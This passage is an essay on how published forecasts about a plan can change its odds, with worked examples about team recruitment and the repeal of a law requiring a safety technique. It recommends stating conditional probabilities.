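Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a plan can affect what it predicts. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on extinction caused a strong reaction although it contained no significant new arguments. He took this as a sign that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people independently of his arguments. He thought that if the pessimism is wrong, it could lead to worse decisions, make many people miserable and damage the community's reputation.

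An optimistic forecast can make itself true by attracting people to the plan. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of success with its present team of five, and a 40% chance with a team of 20. If the researcher publishes 20%, nobody new joins and 20% is correct. If she publishes 40%, 15 people join and 40% is correct. She could be perfectly calibrated either way, so a listener can't tell from her calibration whether her forecasts influenced the plan's chance of success. If the 15 people leave other promising plans to join, this plan's chance may rise while the chance that at least one plan succeeds falls.

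An optimistic forecast can also make itself wrong by leading other people to relax. Suppose a technique has a 60% chance of being ready in time. Developers are 90% likely to use it if the law requires them to and 50% likely if it doesn't, so the plan has a 54% chance of success with the law and a 30% chance without it. Officials will repeal the law if the researcher publishes a figure above 50%. No figure she publishes can then be accurate, because any figure above 50% leads to repeal and a true chance of 30%, while any figure of 50% or less leaves the law in place and the true chance at 54%.

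This depends on the officials' sharp cut-off. If their chance of keeping the law fell steadily from 100% when she said 30% to zero when she said 54%, she could say 42% and be right. But that figure would mostly be a prediction about how officials respond to her forecast, which is outside her field.

She can avoid the difficulty by publishing the conditional figures, "54% if the law stays and 30% if it goes". Both remain correct whatever the officials decide, and the officials can see that repealing the law would lower the plan's chance of success by 24 percentage points. For the plan that needs more people, she could say "20% with the five of us, 40% with 20 people". This also removes an excuse for exaggeration, because she can recruit the larger team without pretending that it already exists.

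A more complete statement would also give the team's budget and estimate what one more person or another million dollars would add. If she also has to give a single figure, she should say how she assumed people would react to it. A listener who hears only "50%" can ask her whether she would still say that if everyone believed her.
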